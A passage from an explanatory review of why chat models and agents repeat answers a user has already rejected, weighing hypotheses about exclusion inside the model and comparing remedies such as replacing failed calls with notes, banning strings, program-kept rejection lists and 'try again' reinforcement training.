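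The status sentence has the same problem. It cut the odds of a repeat to about a quarter of those with the plain list of names. If the listed edits were equally attractive under both wordings, λ would have increased by 1.44. But the status sentence could also have made those edits less attractive or drawn the model's attention to others. The experiment shows that the wording changes what the models choose, but it doesn't identify the reason.

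The no-history test has a similar limit. It removed the scores and the failures as well as the rejections, so the rejections alone may not explain the difference it made. The comparison still shows that the models had a preference that the penalty had to overcome.

An optimization loop also differs from a chat in ways that could affect how often models repeat rejected answers. In the loop, a program rejects an edit by reporting a disappointing score, whereas in a chat a person says "no". The loop's rejection also applies only to the current version of the agent. The proposer chooses from a fixed menu that always shows the untried edits. A chat model trying to identify a half-remembered film has to recall the alternatives itself, which might make repeats more common, although an angry user might make them less common. The three proposers were open models of moderate size, and their results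 varied so much that the average is a poor predictor of how another model would behave.

### Reciting a constraint and obeying it

A user who is tired of *The Truman Show* may ask the model which films she has ruled out. If it lists them correctly, she will probably expect it to avoid them. Kruthof (2026), in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, shows that this doesn't follow. (An earlier version of the paper had the title *Models Recall What They Violate*.)

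Kruthof wrote 38 briefs for scientific research projects, each with five to eight firm constraints, such as a budget limit, and a few forbidden approaches. Seven models each wrote a proposal and, in the main condition, revised it over six turns while the user asked for more novelty, a stronger design or an additional component. After each of the first five turns, Kruthof copied the conversation and asked the model in the copy to restate the constraints, so the model never saw its restatement in the main conversation.

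The models' final restatements of the constraints all reached the required accuracy of 80%, apart from some answers that a length limit had cut short. Another model then judged whether the finished proposals obeyed the constraints. Kruthof's main measure is the *knows-but-violates* rate, the share of proposals that stretched or broke at least one constraint although the model had restated them correctly. This rate ranged from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 93.4% for Llama 3.3 70B when Claude Opus 4.6 was the judge, and from 42.1% to 98.7% when GPT-5.4 was the judge.

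These rates overstate the problem. A proposal counts as offending even if it only slightly stretches one of eight constraints, and Opus judged that 91% of the offending proposals had stretched a constraint rather than broken it. In a separate count, Opus found that models under pressure failed to satisfy between 2.6% and 15.2% of the constraints, depending on the model. But human raters found more outright violations than Opus did, so overly strict judging does not fully explain the rates. In the 109 proposals they rated, the share with at least one outright violation was 7.7% when the model wrote a single version and 36.6% when the user kept asking for improvements.

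The constraints were in the transcript throughout, so the restatements show only that the model could find and copy them when asked, not that it remembered them. During a revision, nobody asked for them, and the user's latest message often conflicted with them, since an additional component tends to cost money. The result is evidence against the model checking an exclusion set before every answer. It doesn't show whether the models failed to consult the constraints or gave them too little weight.

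Shkolnikov's argument about secret numbers also applies here. Asking the model to restate the constraints adds new text, which changes what the model does next. A correct list of rejected films is therefore evidence that the model can find them when asked, but it doesn't show whether the model had considered them when it suggested *The Truman Show*.

### Looking for exclusion inside the model

A model's internal activity might distinguish a weak preference from a strong penalty, which its choices alone can't do. In *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, Yan and Jia (2025) studied the related problem of how a model lists several correct answers without repeating one. They asked Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B for three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with a given actor.

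These two models apparently avoid repeating answers by suppressing the ones already given, rather than by keeping track of the ones they have left. Suppose a model has already named *The Truman Show* as a Jim Carrey film and is about to name another. Its middle and later layers raise the scores of all three films it will eventually list, including *The Truman Show*. From about layer 28 of 32, the attention heads then attend to that title in the transcript and lower its score, and the feed-forward networks lower it further. The model repeats these steps for the next film.

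To check that the earlier answers affected the next one, Yan and Jia added random noise to the model's internal representation of them, then restored one part at a time. Restoring the most important parts changed the probability of the next answer by about 0.55 or more. So the model seems to avoid repeats by rereading the transcript each time and lowering the scores of the answers it finds there.

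However, nobody had rejected these answers. Like the copy-suppression head in GPT-2, the mechanism might respond to any title the model has already named, rejected or not. The study also analyzes only the 1,285 of 8,790 actors for whom Llama 3 named three correct films, so it leaves out any lists in which the model repeated a film. It therefore can't show how the mechanism fails, if such a failure is what causes immediate repeats.

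The removal tag that Tang and colleagues found in the boxes experiment is a little closer to a rejection, but it is too crude to serve as an exclusion set because it isn't tied to a particular box.

### Weighing the hypotheses

The results fit the strict stored-set hypothesis poorly. A model that checked every answer against a complete list would not have chosen visibly rejected edits in 36% of cases, and a reminder that they had been rejected would not have helped so much. A list with gaps also fits poorly, because it should let weak and strong candidates through equally often, and at least Gemma and Qwen were worse at excluding strong ones.

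An ordinary chat model almost certainly relies on rereading in one sense, since the conversation is its only record of what the user rejected. But rereading alone doesn't explain why a model would overlook a rejection in the line just above its reply. A penalty on rejected answers explains this easily when the model strongly favours the rejected answer, which can still score highest after the penalty. However, this explanation can fit almost any result if the size of the penalty, λ, can vary between models, prompts and wordings.

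Rana's experiment with forbidden words suggests that λ varies a great deal, since the prohibition tended either to work almost completely or to have little effect. Yet the prohibition failed most often for the words the model was otherwise most likely to use, as the penalty hypothesis predicts. The most plausible account at present is that the model rereads the transcript for each answer and applies a penalty whose size depends on how well it has detected the rejection.

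### Observations that would decide between them

A direct test would first measure how likely a model is to name each of several films before the user has rejected any. The researcher would then reject each film in a separate copy of the conversation, using the same words each time. If the model stored a set of excluded films, the probability of every rejected film would drop to zero. If it applied a constant penalty, each rejected film would lose the same amount in log-odds, so the films that were most likely at first would remain fairly likely. If it missed some rejections, a few films would keep their old probability while the rest dropped to zero, and which films kept it would not depend on how likely they had been at first.

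Another test is to reject a second film. In the example with λ = 3, the probability of *The Truman Show*, the first film rejected, rises from 0.10 to 0.24 when the user also rejects *Dark City*. A stored set would keep it at zero. A rise would not prove that the penalty is constant, because the model might have missed the first rejection, which is now further back. The researcher could separate the two explanations by replacing the second rejection with a neutral message of the same length.

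The user could also take back a rejection by writing that the film might be *Dark City* after all. A model that keeps a set of excluded candidates should then remove the title from the set and give it roughly its original probability. A model that was avoiding the title only because it had already appeared would keep avoiding it.

Finally, researchers could look for the set itself by training a probe to tell from a model's internal activity whether the user has ruled out a particular film. To count as evidence, the probe would have to distinguish films the user rejected from films she only mentioned. It should also work for films nobody has named, such as one she ruled out by saying that the man was in a car. The researchers would then have to erase the signal and see whether the model became more likely to suggest the film. Without this test, the probe might only have found information that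 the model contains but doesn't use.

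## What reduces repetition

To reduce repetition, a developer can change the transcript, filter the model's answers before the user sees them, or train the model differently. A user can only change the transcript. Researchers have mostly tested these remedies on small models or maths problems, and several tests measured whether the model eventually succeeded rather than whether it stopped repeating itself.

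### Describing a failure without quoting it

In small agents, a failed call becomes more likely mainly because its exact words are in the transcript, so one remedy is to remove them. Gumaan replaced each failed call with a short software-written note that named the tool and the kind of error. Compared with the usual transcript, the note lowered the log-probability of the failed call by 13.22 nats on average, which removed 76% of the increase the usual transcript had caused.

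Because this is a percentage of a logarithm, it overstates the remedy's effect. The remaining 4 nats or so still made the failed call about 60 times as likely as before the attempt, down from 35 million times. With the remedy, greedy decoding almost never reproduced the call. In the program-repair test, the note even made the failed program less likely than it had been at the start.

On two models, a note saying only that attempt 1 had failed reduced repetition at least as much as one that also explained the error. Adding an instruction not to repeat failed calls to the usual transcript had no measurable effect on the probability of a failed call being repeated (+0.07 nats, 95% interval −0.07 to +0.21).

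Gumaan then let a model with half a billion parameters act freely on 24 office tasks, with up to six steps per task. The table compares six versions of the software, including one that bans exact strings, explained later in this section. A task "ended in a loop" if the agent used all its steps and repeated at least one action.

| Change to the software | Tasks solved | Failed actions that copied an earlier failure | Tasks that ended in a loop | Tokens written per task |
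|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 31% | 7 | 67 |
| "Do not repeat" instruction | 14 | 24% | 4 | 47 |
| Note instead of the failed call | 8 | 16% | 2 | 64 |
| Failed call deleted | 8 | 80% | 16 | 69 |
| Exact string banned | 10 | 8% | 3 | 69 |
| Note and ban together | 8 | 7% | 1 | 66 |

The note didn't increase token use and halved the rate of exact copies, although with so few tasks the difference could be chance. It didn't help the agent finish its work. The instruction had no clear effect on copying, but with it the agent solved four more tasks and wrote less. Gumaan doesn't claim to know why. Repetition was only one of the agent's problems, as 18% of its actions were ordinary prose where the software expected a call.

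The note would be harder to use in a chat. Suppose the software replaced the model's first answer with "The model suggested a film, and the user rejected it." The model would have no title to copy, but it would also have no record of which film to avoid. If it gave *The Truman Show* a probability of 0.7 before the conversation began, it would probably name the film again. Similarly, when Gumaan combined the note with the ban, the ban still blocked a call about half as often as it did with the full transcript, because the model could produce the same wrong call from the task alone.

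In *Visible but Not Avoided*, by contrast, naming the rejected edits and stating their status cut repeats sharply. The models in that study were at least 14 times as large as any Gumaan tested, and may have been better able to use the label "rejected". Keeping the title and clearly marking it as wrong is probably better for a modern chatbot.

### Starting again in a clean context

Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, argues that an agent should always clear its context before it tries a task again. The argument rests on a simple model of an agent that has to get T steps right in a row. Each step fails with probability ε₀ in a clean context and with a higher probability, ε₁, once the transcript contains a failed attempt. The first attempt therefore succeeds with probability p₀ = (1 − ε₀)ᵀ and each later one with probability p₁ = (1 − ε₁)ᵀ. The chance of success within K attempts is

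1 − (1 − p₀)(1 − p₁)ᴷ⁻¹ if the failures stay in the transcript, and

1 − (1 − p₀)ᴷ if the software clears them.

The second figure is always higher, but only because p₁ is assumed to be smaller than p₀. Data are needed to test whether failed attempts really do this much harm.

Yang uses published results from Verdent, a coding agent that fixed 76.1% of a set of real software bugs on its first attempt and 81.2% within three. If the three attempts had been independent, it would have fixed 98.6%. Yang attributes the gap to the failed attempts in the transcript, and calculates that later attempts succeeded only 11.3% of the time. Yang's model reproduces the 81.2% almost exactly because the 11.3% was calculated from it, so the match doesn't test the model.

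A gap like this would also appear if some bugs were simply harder than others, since an agent that fails once has probably met a hard one. Another agent, USEagent, started afresh on each attempt and solved 33.2% of its tasks on the first try and 49.5% within five, although independent tries would have reached 86.7%. Putting 33.2% and 49.5% into the formula for a contaminated transcript gives later attempts an apparent success rate of only 7%, even though none of them had a failed attempt in its context. Yang attributes the USEagent gap to task difficulty but makes no allowance for difficulty in the Verdent figures, so the true effect of the transcript could be much smaller than the model's estimate.

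In the office tasks, deleting the failed call led to more repetition than any other option, raising the rate of exact copies from 31% to 80%. Deleting the call restored the text that had led to the mistake, and because the agent used greedy decoding, it made the same mistake again. 80% is close to the highest possible rate, because the first failure can't be a copy of an earlier one. An agent that makes the same wrong call five times has copied an earlier failure in four of the five.

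These results are compatible because Yang calculates how often an agent solves its task, while Gumaan counts how often it copies a failure. Yang's model also treats every attempt as a new random draw, so a second attempt can succeed even if the input hasn't changed, which can't happen with greedy decoding.

When replies are sampled, starting a new chat helps only if the transcript has made the wrong answer more likely than it was originally. Suppose *The Truman Show* had a probability of 0.7 at first, and the user's rejection lowered it to 0.4. Asking the same question in a new chat would return it to 0.7. If copying had instead raised it to 0.9, a new chat would help, but the model would still suggest the same film 70% of the time.

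Gumaan concludes that the text after a failure must differ from the text before it in something other than the failed call. Wan and colleagues' finding that maze agents did much better when the software cleared their history is consistent with this. The agents' replies were sampled, and an agent that had moved since its last mistake faced a different question.

### Raising the temperature and discarding old answers

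Greedy decoding can trap a model on one answer, so Jiang and colleagues tried raising the temperature as the rejections accumulated. They started two Llama 4 models at temperature 0 and raised it by 0.15 for each new attempt. This alone brought minimal improvement. The replies became more varied, but there were so many possible wrong answers that the variety often didn't lead to the right one.

The schedule was also slow to have much effect. Suppose a model gives the three films probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 at temperature 1, and the rejections don't change them. At temperature 0.15, it would still name *The Truman Show* more than 99.9% of the time. By the fifth reply, at 0.6, the figure would be 86%, and by the tenth, at 1.35, 61%. Raising the temperature favours less likely answers, whether or not the user has rejected them.

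A more selective method is to draw 25 replies, discard the old answers and choose among the new ones, as described earlier. Jiang and colleagues reported substantive gains on both multiple-choice and open questions when they combined this method with the rising temperature. But nine retries would require 225 replies instead of nine.

Some multiple-choice questions still went unsolved, although none had more than ten options and the models had ten tries. If the filter had found an untried option each time, the model would have reached the right one. So for these questions, at some point all 25 replies must have either repeated options the model had already tried or contained no readable choice. The filter couldn't help then because it can only select from the replies the model writes.

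When the model chooses from a fixed list, the software can prevent repetition by removing rejected options before asking the model again. The program that tested 40 edits to a phone agent could have done this. It isn't possible when a user is trying to identify a half-remembered film, because there is no fixed list of options.

### Banning the exact words

Decoding software can also prevent a model from writing a particular string. In the version that Gumaan used, the software compares the latest tokens with the start of each banned string and blocks the token that would complete the string. To ban *The Truman Show*, it would set the probability of "Show" to zero once the model had written "The Truman". Blocking the first token, "The", would also prevent the model from writing *The Thirteenth Floor*.

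The ban reduced exact copies from 31% to 8% of failed actions without requiring the model to write extra text. But the agent solved the same number of tasks as before. The remaining copies were fragments that the software couldn't read as calls, such as unfinished prose.

A ban may achieve little, as one task shows. The agent had to convert 88 kilometres to miles and save the result in a file. With the usual transcript, it made the same faulty file-saving call five times in a row. With the ban, it made that call once, then kept making it with pieces of the error message added as an extra argument. None was an exact copy, so the repeat rate for this task fell to zero, but every call still contained the original fault.

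The looser count, which ignores the order of arguments, fell by just as much, and Gumaan takes this as a sign that the agent was now writing different calls. But that count can't detect a repeat with an extra argument, so it would have missed this example too.

A reworded repeat gets past the ban in the same way. In the film conversation, the model's fifth answer described *The Truman Show* as the 1998 Peter Weir film with Jim Carrey, without using the title. To block that answer, the software would have to ban the names of the director and star and every way of summarising the plot, which would also block a lot of harmless text. Even a ban on the title alone would stop the model from writing "I know it isn't *The Truman Show*" or comparing that film by name with a new suggestion.

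### A list kept by the program

A better design would compare answers instead of strings. The program keeps a list of rejected films, identifies the film proposed in each draft reply, and checks it against the list. If the film is there, the program discards the draft and has the model write another. The list is a real exclusion set, but it is part of the software around the model, not the model itself.

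Asking the model to remember rejected answers is less reliable than using a program to check for them. The request only adds text to the transcript, and the model may overlook it or give it too little weight. Even the most explicit reminder in *Visible but Not Avoided* didn't prevent every repeat. A program checks its list every time, regardless of how long the conversation is or how likely the model is to repeat the old answer.

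A program that filters out drafts repeating a rejected answer depends on its test of whether two answers are the same. Suppose the test detects a rejected film in 95% of the drafts that propose one and never mistakes a new film for an old one. If the model proposes rejected films in 70% of its drafts, then of every 1,000 drafts, 300 contain a new film and 35 contain an old one that the test misses. About 10% of the replies that reach the user are therefore repeats. If the model proposes rejected films in 93% of its drafts, the share of repeats rises to about 40%, and the program needs between eight and nine drafts for each reply it shows. A test that is good enough for one model may therefore be inadequate for a model that proposes rejected answers more often.

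A test that is too loose causes the opposite problem and may discard *Dark City* before the user has considered it. The program also has to detect when the user withdraws a rejection or moves on to another question. If every draft contains a rejected film, the program needs a way to stop, such as prompting the model to request another detail from the user.

### Training with "try again"

These remedies all leave the model unchanged. Liu and colleagues instead used their five-turn "try again" test to train the model. Each conversation ended as soon as the model answered correctly, and earlier correct answers earned larger rewards.

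From this reward they subtracted a repetition penalty,

λ(1 − E/T),

where E/T is the effective-answer ratio and λ sets the size of the penalty. (This λ has nothing to do with the exclusion penalty discussed earlier.) The ratio for the film conversation is 0.4, so with λ = 0.5 the penalty is 0.5 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.3. A model that gave the same answer five times would lose 0.4, and one that gave five different answers would lose nothing.

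A high λ can make training favour a model that never finds the right answer over one that finds it after repeating itself. Under one of the reward schedules they tested, a right answer is worth 0.5 on the first turn, and its value halves each turn, to about 0.03 on the fifth. Suppose the model had finally named *The Thirteenth Floor* on its fifth turn, after naming *The Truman Show* three times and *Dark City* once. It would have three effective answers, so with λ = 0.5 its penalty would be 0.2 and its total reward about −0.17. A model that named five different wrong films would get zero. The model that found the film would score higher only if λ were below about 0.08.

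During training, the share of effective answers rose from 80% to over 90%, but part of that rise may reflect better maths rather than less repetition. A problem that the model solves on its first try has one effective answer in one turn, or 100%. If the average includes such problems, it rises as the model solves more problems on the first try.

The table shows how many problems the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model solved within five tries. The single-turn and "try again" versions both trained on maths.

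| Test | Before training | Single-turn training | "Try again" training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMQ-Math (maths, as in training) | 52.3% | 79.7% | 88.5% |
| TheoremQA (mathematical theorems) | 28.3% | 32.0% | 40.8% |
| HotpotQA (factual questions) | 7.8% | 19.5% | 26.6% |
| MMLU (many academic subjects) | 75.2% | 66.8% | 85.2% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 51.6% | 50.1% | 52.3% |

"Try again" training beat single-turn training on all five. Results for other models were less consistent. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, for example, solved 62.5% of GPQA before either kind of training and 56.9% after "try again" training. The feedback seems to have mattered. In a separate comparison, training with the message produced a peak success rate over 8% higher than training with the same number of turns and no message. Other wordings of the message worked about equally well.

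### Exclusion or variety

A model can score better after this training by avoiding answers the user has rejected, or just by giving more varied answers. The multiple-choice tests help distinguish the two. MMLU and GPQA questions normally have four options, so a model that never repeated a rejected answer would score 100% within five tries. Five random guesses, with repeats allowed, would find the right option 76% of the time.

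After "try again" training, the 3-billion-parameter model solved 85.2% of MMLU, somewhat better than random guessing, and 52.3% of GPQA, much worse than random guessing. Unless many of its replies contained no readable choice, it was still repeating rejected options on nearly half of the GPQA questions. The training made the model more likely to change its answer, at least in some subjects, but didn't teach it to reliably avoid options that had already been rejected.

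Liu and colleagues point out that a model could, in theory, exclude every rejected answer. But their training only makes repetition less rewarding, and the model may learn any behaviour that gets more reward.

In *Learning from Failures in Multi-Attempt Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Du and Fu (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter maths model on 8,000 questions, with a random limit of one to five attempts at each. After a wrong answer, they told the model that it was wrong, to try alternatives, and how many attempts remained. The model earned +1 for a right answer on any attempt and −0.5 if it failed but used the correct format. Repeating a wrong answer used up an attempt but carried no separate penalty. The training took 1.28 million samples, so the method suits developers with a budget for training.

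Averaged over five maths tests, the multi-attempt model's accuracy rose from 45.6% with one attempt to 52.5% with two. The same model with single-turn training went from 42.3% to 43.2%. The second attempt corrected about one in eight of the multi-attempt model's errors, compared with about one in 64 of the single-turn model's. Third and fourth attempts added only 1.3 points more.

These are accuracy figures, so they don't show how often either model repeated itself. In an example from Chung and colleagues, the model has to find a number c and considers both 140/3 and 14 in its first reply. It chooses 140/3, and after the rejection it chooses 14, which is correct. The model seems to have eliminated one of two candidates it already had. This would also explain why the gains faded after the second attempt, if the model seldom had a third candidate worth trying.

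In *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, Chen and colleagues tried to stop models from reusing old reasoning after the user adds or corrects a fact, which is a different problem from repeating rejected answers. Their method, reinforcement learning with *single-turn anchors*, uses the fact that models often solve a problem when all the information comes in one message. They kept only the conversations in which the model did worse than it would have done with a single message, and trained it on its last reply. The reply earned one reward for being correct and another for being probable under the original model given all the information in one message, measured as the geometric mean of the reply's token probabilities. They report that the method outperformed ordinary fine-tuning, and that training on maths also helped with programming.

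This training teaches a model to answer a conversation as it would answer an equivalent single message, rather than to exclude or vary answers. It could still help with rejected answers. The equivalent single message would describe the film and add that it isn't *The Truman Show*. The training rewards a different film if the model obeys that message, but rewards the repeat if the model still names *The Truman Show*. The method can therefore remove the harm done by the earlier turns, but it can't correct a preference the model has even without them.

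The Intent-Eval paper, *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, uses *self-distillation*, which trains a model on its own outputs. The aim is to stop the model from following a proposal the user has dropped. But a model could learn to always return to the user's original request, such as 4 bags of onions, without learning to find a new answer after a rejection.

### Training a model off a correct answer

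A model that learns to change its answer after every rejection will also change correct answers. In the training by Liu and colleagues, the conversation ends at the first correct answer, so the user never rejects one, and the repetition penalty can't directly punish the model for repeating one. But every "Try Again" in training follows a mistake, so nothing in the training teaches the model that a user might be wrong. The training by Chung and colleagues has the same gap.

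A model trained on problems that end at the first correct answer learns only that repeating a rejected answer is never rewarded. It may therefore abandon a correct answer when a user wrongly insists that seven times eight is 54. The usual test, which counts problems solved within five tries, wouldn't reveal any such damage because it also stops at the first correct answer.

A model trained to treat every rejection as correct can learn to give up correct answers. To prevent this, training could include users who wrongly reject correct answers, and reward the model for keeping those answers. This makes the task harder, because the model must judge whether the user is right, and it may learn to repeat wrong answers. Chung and colleagues describe a related difficulty with SCoRe, an earlier method that asks for a second attempt without telling the model whether the first was correct. The model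 can then learn to copy its first attempt, and SCoRe needs a careful two-stage procedure to prevent this.

Questions of taste, such as what to name a cat, involve no such conflict, so a strict list kept by a program would be the right remedy there.

### What a user can do in a chat

A user can't ban strings or retrain the model, but she can list every rejected answer in her latest message and say that each one is wrong, for example "It isn't *The Truman Show* or *Dark City*. I've checked both, so please don't suggest either again." A sentence like this prevented most repeats in the phone-agent loop, while a list of names alone helped much less. She can also ask the model to check its answer against the list before replying, or choose a version that reasons first, since the thinking model in that study repeated itself far less often.

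Adding information may help more than any wording of the rejection, because it can also point to the right answer. Suppose the three films have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the user remembers that the city turned out to be a computer simulation. Suppose also that this detail is 18 times as likely to come from someone who saw *The Thirteenth Floor* as from someone who saw *The Truman Show*, and three times as likely as from someone who saw *Dark City*. A model that weighed the detail properly would now give *The Thirteenth Floor* about 0.49, *Dark City* 0.32 and *The Truman Show* 0.19. Ruling out *The Truman Show* without the new detail would have made *Dark City* the most likely film, at 0.67. Real models don't calculate this neatly, but in tests by Jiang and colleagues, models given detailed feedback did solve many of the questions that had remained unsolved after "The answer is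 wrong!"

If the conversation already contains several wrong answers, a new chat may be worth trying. In Laban and Hayashi's experiment, GPT-4o did much better with a full list of the information in a new conversation than with a similar list at the end of an old one. The user would still need to change her question, because the original wording will probably lead to *The Truman Show* again. She could include every detail she has remembered since and the films she has ruled out. If the model still names one of those films, it may not be able to identify the right one, and a film forum is probably a better place to ask.
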